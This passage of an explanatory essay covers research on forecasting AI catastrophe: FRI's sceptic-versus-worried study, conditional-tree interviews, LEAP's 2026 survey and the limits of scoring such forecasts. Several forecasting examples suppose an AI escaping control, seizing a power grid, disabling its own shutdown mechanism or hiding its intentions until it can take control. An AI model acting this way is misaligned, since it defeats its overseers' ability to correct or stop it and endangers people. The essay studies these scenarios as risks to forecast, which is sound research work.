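A question can be informative for both groups without bringing them closer together. To measure agreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant, for a total of 121 pairs, and calculated how far apart the two members of each pair would be after learning the answer.

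The question about METR was expected to reduce disagreement the most. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reported the dangerous abilities, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. The sceptic gave such a report a 15% chance and the worried participant 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22%. FRI published an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than the original. A simple weighted average of the two gaps is closer to 21.7, and the difference is probably due to FRI measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

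This small gain depends on the pair disagreeing about how likely the report is. If they agreed, each person's average forecast after learning whether the report came out would equal their starting forecast, and the expected gap would still be 22.7 percentage points. The gap shrinks because FRI's combined probability for the report is lower than the worried participant's, so she is more likely to be reassured than she expects.

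By the same measure, other questions would narrow the median pair's gap less, with one about progress in robotics narrowing it by 2.8% and one about war between major powers by 2.1%. Some questions would widen the gap. The one about safety researchers would increase disagreement by 10%, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the worried participants would then become more worried while most sceptics would not change their estimates.

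Most of the questions are not due to resolve until 2030, and those about what superforecasters will think in 2030 can't resolve earlier. The METR question could resolve YES at any time, but only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading models have all three abilities. FRI does not appear to have announced a resolution by October 2026.

### What still divided the groups

The groups largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society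 might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

The two groups also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. The worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

The two groups also started from opposite assumptions. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and worried participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' approach gives a 3% chance of extinction and the worried group's gives 97%. An early event that changed one of the steps would leave most of this difference in place.

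Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would be good or bad news. Ten said they would raise their forecast of a catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said they would lower it and four said they would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

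### Conditional trees

FRI also interviewed experts individually to look for better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 interviews, 21 with experts on AI and existential risk and three with superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened.

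These answers form a tree. In the example above, an AI escape raises the extinction forecast from 5% to 13%. The forecaster might add that, after an escape, there is a 25% chance that an AI seizes control of a country's power grid by 2050. Her extinction forecast would then be 34% if that happens and 6% if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 13%. The path with both events has a 5% chance (0.2 × 0.25) and accounts for 1.7 of the original 5 points of risk. The tree shows which events worry her most and when she would expect to see them.

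FRI turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how their extinction forecast would change if it happened. FRI then compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were 11 times as informative, but this was not statistically significant.

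The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, offered 6.3% of the greatest possible gain, while the best one from the platforms, about success in controlling very advanced AI, offered 0.28%. Another strong question from the interviews was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's adults from voting. Harms caused by AI were the subject of 7% of the platforms' AI questions, compared with 20% of those from the interviews.

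The platforms' questions may be good despite their low scores, because users choose questions that interest them or seem important, whereas FRI's interviewers asked for events that would change people's minds about extinction. All eight superforecasters were also relatively sceptical about the risk, and more worried people might have ranked the questions differently.

A high score also shows only that forecasters expect the answer to a question to change their minds, and they may be wrong to let it. For example, a forecaster who mistakenly believed that AI would turn on people as soon as it could write a great novel would find a question about when AI will write one extremely informative.

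FRI put several of the best questions on forecasting platforms. The Metaculus question by lbiii about extinction by AI belongs to the same project.

### LEAP's forecasts of smaller disasters

In its survey of May and June 2026, LEAP asked about both a global catastrophe and much smaller disasters. The table shows experts' median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

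| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share of the risk is about 30%.

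Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

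LEAP also asked about developments that people can track sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the forecast was about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

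The fivefold difference in the risk of catastrophe reflects what respondents believed about faster progress, not an observed effect of it. They imagined one world with slow progress and another with rapid progress, and those who thought speed was dangerous gave a higher risk for the faster one. Asking for the two answers together may also have encouraged people to make them different.

Even if all the forecasts were correct, slowing AI down might not reduce the risk by a factor of five. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if governments are racing each other and 2% if they aren't, whatever the speed of progress. If such a race occurs in 80% of the worlds with rapid progress and in none of those with slow progress, the risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. That is again a fivefold difference, but slowing AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

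Both optimists and pessimists among the respondents argued that speed itself matters because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. That is plausible, but the survey can't measure how much of the difference it explains.

### The step that nobody can score

Platforms can score forecasts of an early event once it happens or its deadline passes, but they still can't score estimates of how much the event changes the risk of extinction. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of an AI escape at 20%. After an escape, one would raise her extinction forecast to 13% and the other to only 6%. If an AI escapes, they get the same score for their escape forecasts, and the escape doesn't show which of them is right about extinction.

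FRI can check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. But this would only test whether forecasters can predict their own reactions, and they struggled to do so in 2023. Over two months that year, worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several of them lowered their forecasts substantially because governments were paying more attention to AI.

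Answers also depended on how long people thought. FRI asked what would follow if, by 2030, AIs killed large numbers of people in one event and even more in another. After about ten minutes, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37%, up from an initial 25%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' forecast rose with more time, from 0.32% to 1.3%.

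People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question supposes that an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster might picture it fighting off a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless program that technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts could then be very different even if they would react the same way to the real event.

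Researchers could narrow the gap between forecasts that can be scored and forecasts of extinction by asking about intermediate events. For example, after an AI disaster with 50 deaths, forecasters could estimate the chance of one with 1,000 deaths within ten years, and platforms could score those estimates afterwards. This would provide some evidence about whether larger disasters follow smaller ones, but testing the forecasts properly would take many disasters. Platforms still could not score forecasts of the last step, from a disaster with survivors to extinction.

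### Do small disasters predict large ones?

An event that people already expect can't raise their forecasts much when it happens. Because the conditional forecasts have to average back to the original, a forecast can rise at most to p/c. Someone who gives a global catastrophe caused by AI a 5% chance by 2100, and a smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050, can go no higher than 8.1% after the smaller disaster:

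0.05 / 0.62 ≈ 0.081

Even that would require her estimate to drop to zero if 2050 passed without such a disaster. The limit is looser for an unexpected event, which is one reason sceptics said they would become about ten times more worried if METR reported the three dangerous abilities.

The kind of disaster matters too. A plane crash caused by a faulty AI program could meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, but it would be weak evidence about whether a more advanced AI would try to take control. An AI deliberately disabling its own shutdown mechanism would be more relevant, even if nobody died.

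Counting small disasters would work best for estimating the risk of large ones if large disasters were just rarer versions of small ones, as titotal assumed when extrapolating from terrorist attacks. Even then, the estimate would depend on how quickly frequency falls with size, because a global catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as a disaster with 50 deaths. If frequency falls with the square root of size, about one in 4,000 disasters that kill at least 50 people will be a global catastrophe. If it falls in direct proportion to size, the figure is one in 16 million. A few dozen small disasters would be too few to tell reliably which pattern is right.

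Small disasters could also make a large one less likely. Some LEAP respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Some of the worried participants in the 2023 study thought even a METR report of dangerous abilities would be partly reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the problem in time.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 5%. After a major AI disaster, she would raise her forecast to 12% if governments responded badly and lower it to 2% if they responded well. Before seeing the response, she would stay at 5% if she thought a good response was 70% likely, but rise to 10% if she thought it was only 20% likely. On a related question, Metaculus users give an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, though only 34 people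 have answered.

Precautions might also leave a large risk in place. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study, asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts gave five of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing one, even if society takes practical precautions. Most of these catastrophes would fall far short of extinction, and an event could qualify on financial losses alone.

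A fall in the number of small disasters does not necessarily mean that the risk of a large one has fallen. Better software might prevent accidents in electricity grids without making an AI any less likely to seek power. If an AI hid its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed, there might be no small disasters of the relevant kind. The worried group considered a lack of warning signs only slightly reassuring. Its median forecast of an existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23% if METR or a similar organization found no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030.
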